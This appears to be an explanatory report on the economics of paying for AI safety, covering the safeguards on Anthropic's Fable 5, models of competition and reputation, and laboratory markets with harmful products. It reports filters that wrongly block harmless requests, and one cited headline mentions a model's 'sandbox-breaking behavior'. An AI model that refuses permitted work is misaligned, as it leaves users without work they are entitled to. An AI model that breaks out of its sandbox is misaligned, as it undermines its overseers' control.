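# Do Buyers Keep Paying for Safer AI When Sellers Compete?

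## What paying for safety means when the product is an AI service

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell artificial intelligence mostly as a service. Customers send requests over the internet and a model returns answers. Some customers pay by the month or by the amount of text, and others use the service free. To keep their models from doing harm, the companies test them before release, filter requests that look dangerous and watch for misuse afterwards. Some of these measures make the service less attractive to buyers. A *safety-costly product* is one whose safety measures raise its price, limit what it does, delay it or burden its users, compared with a rival that lacks them.

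If buyers keep choosing a safer AI service over its rivals, its maker can afford to continue the safety work. If they switch to a rival, the maker has to fund that work out of profit, hope that competitors adopt similar measures or lawmakers require them, or stop the work. Two terms help distinguish these cases. A buyer's *willingness to pay* for a safety measure is the most the buyer would give up for it, in money or an equivalent. The *price premium* is the price of the safer product minus the price of its cheaper rival.

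### What the buyer gives up

Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic put on general sale in June 2026, imposed several of these costs at once.

Price is the most obvious cost of safety and, in AI, the hardest to isolate. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 sold at twice the price of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most advanced model, but Fable 5 is also much more capable, so the difference is not a safety premium. A closer comparison is Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic priced the two identically, at $10 per million input tokens (small units of text) and $50 per million output tokens. Buyers therefore paid nothing extra for the safeguards, although only approved partners could buy Mythos 5. A small charge for safety came later. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that businesses that want to keep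 their own safety logs must pay for the storage, a fee that Anthropic expects to be "immaterial".

A second drawback is over-refusal, where a model refuses or a filter blocks a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make it refuse more harmless ones too. In tests on everyday harmless text, versions of the purpose-built filter in *PGuard* (2026) blocked between 3.69 and 5.05 percent of queries on average.

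Weaker performance is a separate burden because the customer still gets an answer, but a worse one. When Fable 5's safety filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the filters broadly, and in launch week the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic said the filters stepped in during under 5 percent of sessions. That figure includes justified interventions, so it is not an error rate. It is also an average, which makes it a poor guide to the effect on a biologist, most of whose questions went to the older model.

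Customers may also have to accept stored logs. Many businesses had expected *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing them. For Fable 5 and its successors, Anthropic keeps both for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says this is because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

Finally, safety can mean waiting longer for a model. Anthropic gave the first model of this class to a limited group of cyber defenders in April 2026 and held back general release until June, when it judged its safeguards strong enough. In November it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic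 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Most of these burdens aren't included in the listed price, but a buyer can still put a dollar value on them. Suppose someone sends 300 harmless requests a month through a filter that wrongly blocks 4 percent of them, or 12 requests. If each wrongful block wastes 50 cents' worth of time, the safer product costs that buyer $6 a month more than an unfiltered rival with the same listed price.

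### Who is buying

AI companies sell to individuals and organisations. Individuals use free plans or pay a fixed monthly subscription. Organisations buy under contract, and many pay for the tokens they use. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Hindustan Times' account of the prospectus for the company's share sale. In 2025 about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue came from customers paying by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). This split doesn't exactly match the one between organisations and individuals, because Anthropic also sells subscriptions to teams and companies.

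Terms also vary by plan. In 2025, Anthropic began training its models on the conversations of users on free and individual monthly plans unless they opted out. The change did not apply to business, education and government customers, as The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* explains. Someone on a free plan can pay a price premium for safety only if the safer service starts to charge. Otherwise, any sacrifice that person makes for safety takes the form of blocked requests, weaker answers, lost privacy or delay.

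### Whom the safety protects

*Buyer-protecting safety* benefits the person or organisation that pays. A bank that buys an AI service, for example, wants its data kept secure and wants fewer costly errors. *Third-party safety* mainly benefits people outside the sale. A filter that stops customers from using Fable 5 to break into other people's networks does nothing for the customers themselves, who may be honest and find the filter annoying. In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is neither buyer nor seller, so a break-in would be a negative externality of selling the model.

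A single safety measure can protect both the customer and other people. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the example of a faulty car brake, which led to a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens in 2018. A working brake protects the people in the car and pedestrians. Anthropic's newer log system for businesses can also protect both groups. The customer stores 30 days of prompts and responses on its own cloud service and holds the encryption keys, while Anthropic's software periodically scans them for signs of sophisticated attacks. If the software finds something, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer gets the details and Anthropic has no access to the data. This benefits the intended victim of the attack, and also the customer if an intruder is using its account.

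The two kinds of safety can also conflict. When Anthropic held the data, as it originally did, the same logs that helped protect outsiders from cyberattacks also kept the buyer's prompts on another company's servers for a month. A firm that objects to such logs may care a great deal about its own safety.

A sale alone doesn't show that the buyer is paying for third-party safety. Suppose a firm would pay $4 a month for intruder alerts and nothing to protect strangers, and a scan that does both costs $3. The firm buys the scan, and strangers are protected for free. But the firm would drop the scan as soon as a competitor offered intruder alerts alone for $2.

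### What "sustained" requires

A single purchase is little evidence that buyers will keep paying for safety. Subscribers decide each month whether to renew, businesses that pay by use can send their next request to another provider, and rivals can change their prices or filters between purchases. Payment is sustained only if the safer product keeps both its price premium and its market share over many rounds of buying.

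Suppose 1,000 subscribers choose between two AI assistants. The plain one sells for $20 a month. The safer one costs its maker $3 more per subscriber and sells for $23, and at first 400 people choose it. Over the next year, the market could develop in several ways.

| | Premium | Buyers of the safer assistant | Premium income per month | Cost of the safeguards per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $3 | 400 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
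| Premium holds, share collapses | $3 | 20 | $60 | $60 |
| Share holds, premium collapses | $0 | 400 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Buyers and seller split the cost | $1 | 400 | $400 | $1,200 |

Tracking only the premium or only market share would miss a collapse in the other. The premium can stay the same even when 980 of the 1,000 subscribers use the assistant without safeguards. Market share can also hold steady after buyers stop paying the premium, while the maker loses $1,200 a month on safety.

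The collapse in share is probably worse for an AI company than the table shows, because much safety work, such as research and testing before release, costs about the same however many people subscribe. If the safeguards cost a flat $1,200 a month, the 20 loyal buyers together contribute only $60. To cover the full cost, each would have to pay a premium of $60.

When buyers value safety at less than it costs, the natural outcome is for the maker and the buyers to split the cost. If the 400 subscribers would each pay at most $1 a month for the safeguards, the product survives only as long as the maker contributes the other $2 per subscriber, or $800 a month in all. If they would each pay $5, any premium between $3 and $5 covers the cost and still leaves them satisfied. Anthropic and its customers split the cost of its log system. According to Pragya's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*,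 the company does not charge for the system, and the customer pays for storage.

Rivals can upset any of these arrangements by cutting prices. If the plain assistant drops to $17 and the safer one stays at $23, the premium doubles to $6, and subscribers who were willing to pay only $3 or $4 extra leave, even though they value safety as much as before. If the safer one drops to $20 in response, its premium and market share stay the same, but its maker loses $3 of revenue per subscriber.

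A rival can also compete by making safety less of a burden. OpenAI has tested a system meant to spot misuse across related requests without retaining customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Sellers can also reduce the burden of their own safeguards. In early testing, Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than the previous version, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A shrinking premium may therefore mean that buyers have lost interest in safety or that safety has become cheaper to supply.

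### Why the market might fail, and the early hope that it would not

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It lists market failure among the main obstacles to managing AI risk, starting with externalities. Many AI harms fall on third parties, and many are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source, so companies have less reason to spend money on preventing them. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the system's price does not reflect.

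Bengio and colleagues think competition makes the problem worse, because a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Anthropic acknowledged a similar risk when it introduced its 30-day logs, which it thought could hurt its business "especially if competitors do not follow". Courts may not be able to solve the problem either. A victim may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firms that build applications on it, the organisations that deploy them and the users. Bengio and colleagues describe these incentives but do not measure what buyers do. They note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited.

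In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, drew a more hopeful view from the economics of product safety. Their argument assumes that companies know how safe their products are and that consumers can find out too, either before release or by seeing what goes wrong afterwards. Consumers who prefer safety will then refuse unsafe products or pay less for them, and a company that sells unsafe products will lose its reputation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has a selfish reason to be careful.

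Askell and colleagues did not think this would be enough for AI. Consumers cannot inspect the safety of a complex model, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and buyers who cannot judge a risk cannot adjust what they pay to account for it. Waiting for accidents to reveal the unsafe products is a poor plan if some accidents are irreversible. Even well-informed buyers may not pay to prevent harm to other people. When a court uses a biased algorithm to assess defendants before trial, the bias hurts the defendants, who did not buy the algorithm.

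They then added competition. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can improve its position by cutting safety work to move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. The companies may all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. Drug companies also gain from being early, and they thought the most plausible reason this doesn't happen in every industry is that regulation, liability and market forces together make established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures. They acknowledged that their argument needs at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and that in some markets latecomers do better.

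Amodei argued in November 2026 that a company can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market-like forces push competitors to copy them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which pushes competitors to race as well. Amodei's evidence comes mainly from the job market, where recruits told other companies which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and those companies then took an interest in it. Amodei wrote only that a similar dynamic sometimes appears with customers.

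## What economic theory predicts about safety premiums under competition

The textbook model of competition predicts that nobody will pay for safety that protects only third parties. Suppose the plain and safer AI assistants from the earlier example are equally useful, and the safer one's extra $3 a month protects only outsiders. Competition pushes each price down to cost, here $20 and $23, so a subscriber who cares only about their own payoff picks the cheaper one. If every subscriber reasons this way, the plain assistant takes the whole market, even if the safeguards would spare strangers $100 of harm for every $3 spent.

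The same selfish subscriber will pay for safety that protects them. If the extra $3 buys data security they value at $8, they will choose the safer assistant. The bleak prediction applies only when the safeguards protect someone else and buyers care only about themselves.

### When buyers differ

Buyers may differ in how much they care about strangers. Suppose that of 1,000 subscribers, 300 would pay nothing to avoid contributing to harm, 300 would pay up to $2 a month, 250 up to $5 and 150 up to $10. The safer assistant's market share is then the fraction of subscribers willing to pay more than the premium. At a premium of $3 a month, 400 people would choose it, or 40 percent. At $1, 700 would choose it, and at $6, 150 would.

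In this model, the same 400 people pay for the safeguards every month as long as costs and preferences stay the same. Competition can even increase the share of subscribers who pay. A company that was alone in offering the safeguards would earn most by charging just under $10 extra and serving only the 150 subscribers who value them most, which would bring in about $1,050 a month after the cost of the safeguards. Charging just under $5 would attract 400 subscribers but bring in only about $800. If a second company offered equally good safeguards, the premium would fall back towards $3 and the share would return to 40 percent.

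The calculation assumes that buyers believe the safety claim. Someone who uses an assistant for a month learns whether it refuses too many requests, but not whether its filters would stop a stranger from planning a cyberattack. This makes the safeguards a *credence good*, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. If buyers think the safeguards have a 50 percent chance of working, they will pay half as much for them. The $5 group then values them at $2.50 and leaves, so the safer assistant keeps only the 150 people in the $10 group.

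### Buyers who ask what their purchase changes

Some buyers care about total harm rather than their own part in it. If they expect someone else to buy the harmful product in their place, they see little point in paying to avoid it. Economists call this the *replacement logic*, and Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman tested it in the laboratory in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*.

Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, model how much one purchase matters in a large market. They assume that each buyer is small relative to the market, rational and concerned only with consequences, and that prices adjust until supply equals demand. When one person buys less of a harmful good, its price falls very slightly. But a huge number of other people face the lower price, and their extra purchases together offset a meaningful fraction of the first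 person's reduction. Kaufmann and colleagues call this dampening.

How much one buyer's cutback lowers total production depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to price. If a $1 fall in price leads producers to make 3 million fewer units and buyers to want 1 million more, supply accounts for three-quarters of the adjustment. When someone buys 100 fewer units, production then falls by 75, and other buyers take the remaining 25. Production falls by nearly the full cutback if producers can expand and shrink at a constant cost, and by almost nothing if capacity is fixed.

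An AI company that is short of computing power is close to the fixed-capacity case. Suppose that for every two people who join the safer assistant, its price rises just enough to send one existing subscriber back to the plain one. A buyer who cares only about consequences, and knows this, halves what they will pay. Combined with doubt about the safety claim, that empties the market for the safer assistant:

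| Subscribers | Most they would pay if they trust the claim | If they give the claim a 50% chance | If other buyers also undo half the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 300 | $2 | $1 | $0.50 |
| 250 | $5 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| 150 | $10 | $5 | $2.50 |
| **Buyers at a $3 premium** | **400** | **150** | **0** |

A buyer's effect is even harder to find when the risk is misuse. An honest subscriber would never have used the plain assistant to attack a network, so switching to the filtered one prevents no attack directly, and an attacker can still subscribe to the plain one. The switch helps only if it changes what companies offer, for instance by leading the plain assistant's maker to add filters.

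Kaufmann and colleagues also find that concern for others can vanish from a market altogether. They consider a clean and a dirty product that are equally useful. One possible outcome is always that both sell at the same price and everyone behaves as if selfish. If each buyer expects all the others to take whichever product is cheaper, then any switch to the clean product sends someone else to the dirty one, and paying extra achieves nothing. When the two products do similar amounts of harm, or when clean producers cannot easily expand, this is the only possible outcome. When the difference in harm is large enough, the clean product can also sell at a premium. The buyer who is just willing to pay it is the one for whom

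premium = concern per unit of harm × share of the switch that survives × difference in harm.

The result depends on producers' costs rising as they expand. If the safer assistant always costs exactly $3 more and both companies can take on any number of subscribers, no buyer's switch is offset by other buyers, and all 400 who trust the claim keep paying. For AI, then, much depends on whether computing power is scarce.

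A buyer who values not taking part in harm ignores whether someone else would buy in their place. Some people, for example, would refuse to buy a stolen bicycle even if they were sure that it would sell within the hour. Such a buyer still discounts a doubtful safety claim. If all 1,000 subscribers were like this, the safer assistant would keep the 150 buyers in the table's third column.

To find out which kind of buyer is more common, Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed 2,000 US consumers in October 2023. They asked what people would pay to reduce their own contribution to harms such as carbon emissions, both when this would lower the global total and when it would not. Half would pay only if the total fell, and 19 percent would pay the same either way. Most people therefore cared about consequences, but 54 percent believed that a change in their own consumption would change the world's consumption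 by the same amount, and only 38 percent expected a smaller effect. Buyers who don't realize that others may consume what they give up can make the same purchases as buyers who simply don't want to take part in the harm. A premium based on this mistake could shrink as buyers learn how the market works, even if their values stay the same. However, the answers were hypothetical and concerned goods such as fuel, meat and clothing.

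### How repeated sales can keep a seller honest

Buyers have less reason to doubt a safety promise if the seller would lose by breaking it. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made this argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), and Carl Shapiro developed it in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983).

Suppose a seller promises high quality, which costs c_H per unit, but could secretly supply low quality at a cost of c_L. It sells at price p. Buyers discover any cheating after one period and never come back. By cheating, the seller saves c_H − c_L once and gives up a profit of p − c_H in every later period. At an interest rate of r per period, those later profits are worth (p − c_H)/r today. The seller stays honest if they are worth at least as much as the saving, which means

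p − c_H ≥ r(c_H − c_L).

With the two assistants, c_H is $23 and c_L is $20. If the interest rate is 1 percent a month, the seller needs a price of at least $23.03, which leaves a profit margin of 3 cents. Secretly dropping the safeguards would save $3 now, and at that interest rate, 3 cents a month forever is also worth $3.

The margin is tiny but necessary. A company that sells at cost loses nothing when its customers leave, so buyers have good reason to distrust its promises. Competition normally pushes prices down to cost, but Shapiro explains why the margin can survive. A new seller has no reputation and can charge only the low-quality price at first. It sells the $23 assistant for $20, loses $3 per subscriber in the first month and earns the money back 3 cents at a time. The margin is a return on that early loss, so it does not attract a rush of new competitors. In Klein and Leffler's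 version, sellers spend the money on things like advertising and brand names, which become worthless if the reputation collapses.

Slow detection makes cheating more tempting, because the seller keeps the $3 every month until someone notices. If detection takes T months, the margin must be at least (c_H − c_L)((1 + r)^T − 1). Rare detection also raises the required margin. If buyers have a small chance of catching the seller each month, the margin must be the original 3 cents divided by that chance. The last column below shows how many of the 1,000 subscribers would pay the resulting premium if they trusted the claim.

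| When buyers discover cheating | Margin needed | Premium over the plain assistant | Subscribers who would pay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | $0.03 | $3.03 | 400 |
| After 2 years | $0.81 | $3.81 | 400 |
| After 10 years | $6.90 | $9.90 | 150 |
| 1 in 100 chance each month | $3.00 | $6.00 | 150 |
| 1 in 250 chance each month | $7.50 | $10.50 | 0 |

Reputation therefore works worst for safeguards against rare events, since years can pass before anyone learns that a safeguard was missing. Outside inspection can partly make up for this delay. An auditor with a 10 percent chance of catching the seller each month would lower the necessary margin to 30 cents.

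The argument also assumes that buyers leave when they discover the cheating. They will if the missing safeguards protected them, but only buyers who care about strangers have a reason to leave over safeguards that protected strangers. The seller must also expect to keep its customers long enough to earn the later profits. An AI company that thinks a rival's next model will take its customers within a year has less to lose by cheating, which has the same effect as a higher interest rate.

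### Whether competition wears down the seller's own ethics

Sellers may care about harm too, and an owner who does might cover part of the cost of safeguards out of profit. Economists disagree about whether owners would keep doing this under competition.

Shleifer (2004) argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that in the short run it often does, even if no one becomes greedier. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct but treat it as a normal good, meaning they buy more of it as their income rises. Suppose one shoe manufacturer starts employing children because they are cheaper, and cuts its prices. Its competitors have to follow, so their owners' incomes fall. Those owners are then willing to spend less on avoiding child labour, and some will go out of business if they don't adopt it.

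Shleifer doubts that shoppers will make companies behave more ethically in the short run, because they want cheaper shoes and most do not care who makes them. He thinks protests work better against companies with profits to spare, such as Nike, which earns extra from its brand. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition also drives economic growth, and richer societies will pay more for ethical behaviour. His argument is verbal and relies on examples, including corruption and manipulated company accounts, and he does not test it against data.

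Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a very different result. In their model each supplier chooses both a price and how ethically to behave, and cares about profit and about the effect on society. They show that the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically a supplier behaves, provided that three assumptions hold:

- Suppliers are consequentialist, so an owner who sells twice as much gives the harm per sale twice the weight.
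- The cost of behaving more ethically is proportional to the quantity sold.
- Prices are free to move.

Suppose a stricter filter would cost an AI company $2 per subscriber and annoy each subscriber as much as a $1 price rise. If the company introduces the filter and cuts its price by $1, subscribers are as satisfied as before and none leave. The filter then costs the company $3 per subscriber, including the price cut. If the owner would give up $3.50 per subscriber to prevent the harm the filter addresses, the company adopts it. That comparison is the same whether the company has one rival or 20.

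This seems to ignore the fact that customers of a company with many rivals are quicker to leave. But tougher competition also shrinks the profit on each customer, so losing one matters less, and Dewatripont and Tirole show that the two effects cancel exactly. In their notation the owner chooses the level of ethics, a, at which

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

The owner compares what they would pay for a little more ethics per unit sold (here, $3.50) with the sum of the extra production cost ($2) and the extra burden on the buyer ($1). The owner goes further as long as the first amount is larger, and this condition does not include the number of rivals.

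Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer because they make a different assumption about how owners respond to lower profits. Their owner would give up $3.50 per subscriber at any level of profit, whereas Shleifer's would give up less as profits fell. Shleifer's assumption seems more realistic for a company close to running out of money, and Dewatripont and Tirole's for one with comfortable reserves.

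Dewatripont and Tirole also describe cases in which their result fails, and several resemble parts of the AI market. If prices are fixed and buyers dislike the safeguards, a supplier can win customers only by loosening them, so more competition makes suppliers behave less ethically. Free AI plans may fit this case, because a company that already charges nothing has no price to cut. If buyers like the safeguards, fixed prices make companies compete to strengthen them.

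The result can also fail for unusually ethical suppliers, because they cannot lose money indefinitely. When buyers dislike the safeguards and competition is intense, every supplier ends up behaving about as ethically as the least ethical profit-making company. One such company entering a market of non-profits is enough to make the others behave less ethically. Even then, the values of customers, workers and investors still affect how suppliers behave. Competition may eliminate safeguards that depend on the owner's conscience, but not those that buyers will pay for. If buyers cannot observe how a supplier behaves, however, their concern does not influence what it does.

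The assumption about costs fits AI least well, because much safety work costs the same however many customers a company has. If testing costs $1,200 a month and the company has 400 subscribers, that is $3 each, and an owner willing to give up $3.50 per subscriber pays for it. If new competitors leave the company with 100 subscribers, the cost rises to $12 each and the owner cancels the programme. The irrelevance result would still hold if competition became tougher without changing how much each company sold, but that condition fails when a company loses customers to new rivals.

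Kaufmann and colleagues' result is compatible with Dewatripont and Tirole's because it concerns buyers. Dewatripont and Tirole treat a buyer's concern as a fixed amount of money per purchase. Kaufmann and colleagues show that a buyer who expects replacement will pay less than that amount, however many sellers there are. So adding a tenth seller to a market of nine might change nothing, even though buyers were already paying less for safety than their values would suggest.

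### A model of AI companies and their business customers

Many AI buyers are firms that build a model into their own products and compete with one another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company provides a model to several such firms. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service, and it might damage an agency's reputation by giving unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

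The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

The firms bear all the costs of accidents, as fines or lost reputation, so the provider profits from safety only because firms will pay higher fees for a safer AI model. Safety in this economic model therefore mostly protects buyers, and harm to outsiders matters only when it costs the firm through a fine or a scandal.

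Competition gives the firms a strong reason to invest in safety. Accidents add to the cost of every sale, so a travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. Each firm therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Tsoy's formulas imply that when five firms sell products with a similarity of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), a firm gains about 3.7 times as much from a small cut in its own costs as the industry gains from that cut. If doubling the amount of safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, competition then raises safety training to about 1.9 times the level that would be most profitable for the industry.

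Tsoy claims that competing firms invest more in safety training than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit, but more competition doesn't always make products safer. When more firms enter the market, each sells less and gains less from safety training, so each does less of it. As the firms' products become more alike, their investment first falls, then rises once the products are similar enough.

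The provider may invest too little in safety. Suppose $1 million of extra safety training would save the firms a combined $1.5 million. The training is worth doing, but the provider has to spend the money before it negotiates fees. If it can then capture only half of the savings, it gets back $750,000 and loses $250,000, so it doesn't do the training. The firms would be willing to cover the cost together, but each negotiates separately. Rivalry makes each firm willing to pay more for a safer model, which can offset this problem when the firms do no safety training of their own. When they still do some, the provider invests less than would be best for the industry.

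The provider also invests more in safety when firms pay a flat subscription than when they pay for each token, because it earns more from a subscription. By this logic, Anthropic's pricing is less favourable to safety investment, since most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use.

Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it does not cover how competition among companies like OpenAI and Anthropic affects safety. He sketches an extension with several providers in which competition lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. That result depends on firms finding it hard to switch providers. If they could switch easily, providers would cut prices until they earned nothing from serving customers.

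Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. This assumption rules out needless refusals and weaker answers, which are among the main reasons a buyer might prefer a less safe rival.

Tsoy limits his conclusions to lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. In his model, accidents are frequent enough that their number grows in proportion to use, and they become steadily less likely as companies add safety data. Firms can therefore predict how much another batch of data will save them and compare that with its price. They have no such record to predict from for a catastrophe that has never happened. A catastrophe could also cost far more than the firm responsible can pay. A firm worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion whether the damage is $2 billion or $200 billion, so the larger damage gives it no more reason to invest in safety.

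## Laboratory markets in which buyers kept paying the premium

In the textbook model, no one buys a product whose extra cost protects only strangers. Economists have tested that prediction by paying volunteers to trade in small markets where a purchase can take real money from a third person. Several later experiments reused the design from *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015).

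Sellers in these markets could offer a *responsible product*, which does no harm to third parties, or a harmful one, which costs less to make but takes money from someone who is neither buyer nor seller each time it is sold. The products are otherwise identical, so buyers who pay extra for the responsible one gain only the knowledge that they haven't hurt anyone. In the terms used for AI services, they are paying purely for third-party safety.

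### One round of trading

Each market has six sellers, five buyers and five third parties, who keep their roles for 24 rounds. Everyone starts each round with 100 points. Each seller chooses either the responsible product, which costs 10 points to make, or the harmful one, which costs nothing, and sets a price between 0 and 50. Buyers then enter one at a time in random order and buy at most one unit from the remaining offers. Either product is worth 50 points to a buyer. The computer pairs each buyer with a random third party, who loses 60 points if that buyer takes the harmful product and can do nothing to prevent it.

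If the responsible product sells for 27 and the harmful one for 22, the three people involved end the round with these amounts:

| | Buyer takes the responsible product | Buyer takes the harmful product |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 100 + 50 − 27 = 123 | 100 + 50 − 22 = 128 |
| Seller | 100 + 27 − 10 = 117 | 100 + 22 = 122 |
| Third party | 100 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| **Total** | **340** | **290** |

The buyer and the seller each give up 5 points when they trade the responsible product instead of the harmful one, and this choice saves the third party 60. Two selfish traders would choose the harmful product, even though it leaves the three people 50 points worse off in total.

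Nobody can build a reputation in this market. The screen hides participants' identities and shuffles the offers every round, so a buyer cannot choose to return to a responsible seller or avoid a harmful one. This removes the repeat business that keeps sellers honest in Klein, Leffler and Shapiro's theory. In the standard version, sellers also cannot cheat, because the screen shows each product's true type.

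Buyers played for small amounts of real money. In later Zurich sessions that used the same rules, 10 points were worth 2.50 Swiss francs, and one randomly chosen round counted for payment. A premium of 5 points therefore cost a buyer 1.25 francs if that round was chosen, or about 5 centimes per round on average.

### A stable share and a rising premium

In the first study, in Switzerland, buyers kept paying the premium. The responsible product made up 44.3 percent of sales, and its share stayed stable across rounds even as the premium rose from 2.7 points to 4.8.

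Bartling and colleagues also estimated how much buyers cared about the third party. In a simple form of their model, a buyer's satisfaction is

own earnings − θ × harm to the third party,

where θ is the weight on the harm. The average buyer gave their own earnings about 11 times as much weight as the third party's losses, so θ was about 1/11. Avoiding a harm of 60 was therefore worth 60/11, or about 5.5 points.

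That is slightly more than the premium of 4.8 but only about half of the extra production cost. The average buyer would therefore have paid the premium in this market but not the full extra cost of the responsible product. Sellers paid the part of that cost the premium did not cover, so they earned 5.2 points less from a responsible sale than from a harmful one.

The 44.3 percent market share is weaker evidence about buyers than it looks. Each seller had only one unit, so much of the share reflects what sellers decided to offer. When all five buyers make a purchase, only one of the six offers goes unsold. If sellers post three responsible offers and three harmful ones, the responsible share must be either 40 or 60 percent, whatever the buyers want. The last buyer in the queue chooses between only two offers, which may be of the same type.

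The same limit brings the replacement logic into play, because the next buyer may take a harmful offer that someone else has passed up.

### Harder competition moved the cost to buyers

Bartling and colleagues increased competition by adding two sellers, so that at least three of the eight offers went unsold each round. The responsible product's share was 54 percent, not significantly different from its share with six sellers. But the premium approached 8 points, which covered nearly four-fifths of the extra cost, compared with about half at the higher premium in the six-seller market.

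The change in the premium fits the textbook model, in which competition pushes both prices down towards cost (here zero and 10), so the gap between them approaches the full difference in cost.

The stable share is more surprising, since a premium of nearly 8 points is well above the 5.5 that the average buyer would pay. The reason is probably that buyers differ a lot in what they would pay. If 54 percent of them would pay 8 points and the rest nothing, the average would be 4.3, so an average of 5.5 is compatible with a large group who would pay 8 or more. The eight-seller market is also a better test of what buyers want, because with four offers of each type, buyers could have pushed the responsible share as low as 20 percent or as high as 80.

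In a later experiment, reported in *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*, Bartling, Valero and Weber removed the limit on supply. Each of six sellers could supply all six buyers, so a single seller with a cheap harmful product could take the entire market. They ran 42 markets for 30 rounds each, with 756 people in total. Sellers chose from 11 versions of the product, which cost between 20 and 30 points to make. Each extra point of cost reduced the harm by 6 points, from 60 for the cheapest version to zero for the most expensive. Every version was worth 70 points to a buyer.

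Bartling and colleagues found that buyers avoided about 33 percent of the possible harm in the first ten rounds. In the markets where conditions then stayed the same, that figure was about 7 percentage points higher over the next 20 rounds, although the evidence for the rise is weak. So cheap, unlimited supplies of the harmful product did not drive out safer versions, at least within 30 rounds.

In those later rounds, the harmful version sold for an average of 1.6 points more than it cost to make, and the harmless version for 3.4 points more. Their prices were therefore about 21.6 and 33.4 points, a gap of 11.8. Buyers of the harmless version paid its entire extra cost plus a slightly larger profit margin.

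| Market | Extra cost of the responsible product | Premium | Part of the extra cost covered by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sellers with one unit each, lower premium | 10 | 2.7 | 27% |
| Six sellers with one unit each, higher premium | 10 | 4.8 | 48% |
| Eight sellers with one unit each | 10 | Nearly 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Six sellers with unlimited units | 10 | 11.8 | 118% |

The market with unlimited units differs from the others in more than its supply, so the table does not isolate the effect of competition. Still, the pattern agrees with the theory. Generous sellers shared the cost when each could make only one sale, but not when any of them could serve the whole market. An AI company with enough computing power can take on new customers quickly, so it is more like a seller with unlimited units. Its buyers may have to be willing to pay the full cost of the safeguards.

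### Richer buyers paid more, partly to the sellers

The experiment with unlimited supply was mainly a test of Shleifer's prediction that people pay more for ethical behaviour as they get richer. Every buyer received 100 points per round for the first ten rounds. In some markets, this income then rose to 200 or 400 for everyone. In others, two buyers got 400 and the other four stayed at 100.

Doubling income raised the percentage of harm avoided by only 1.3 points more than in markets with unchanged incomes, a difference that could easily be chance. Quadrupling income raised it by about 38 points more than in those markets. When only two buyers became rich, those two avoided much more harm than before, but the market as a whole barely changed. The poorer buyers behaved much as they had in the first ten rounds.

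Sellers also charged more, especially for the harmless version. Adding the average profit margins in the later rounds to production costs gives these prices:

| Buyers' income in later rounds | Price of the harmful version | Price of the harmless version | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.6 | 33.4 | 11.8 |
| 200 | 22.3 | 37.8 | 15.5 |
| 400 | 23.5 | 44.8 | 21.3 |
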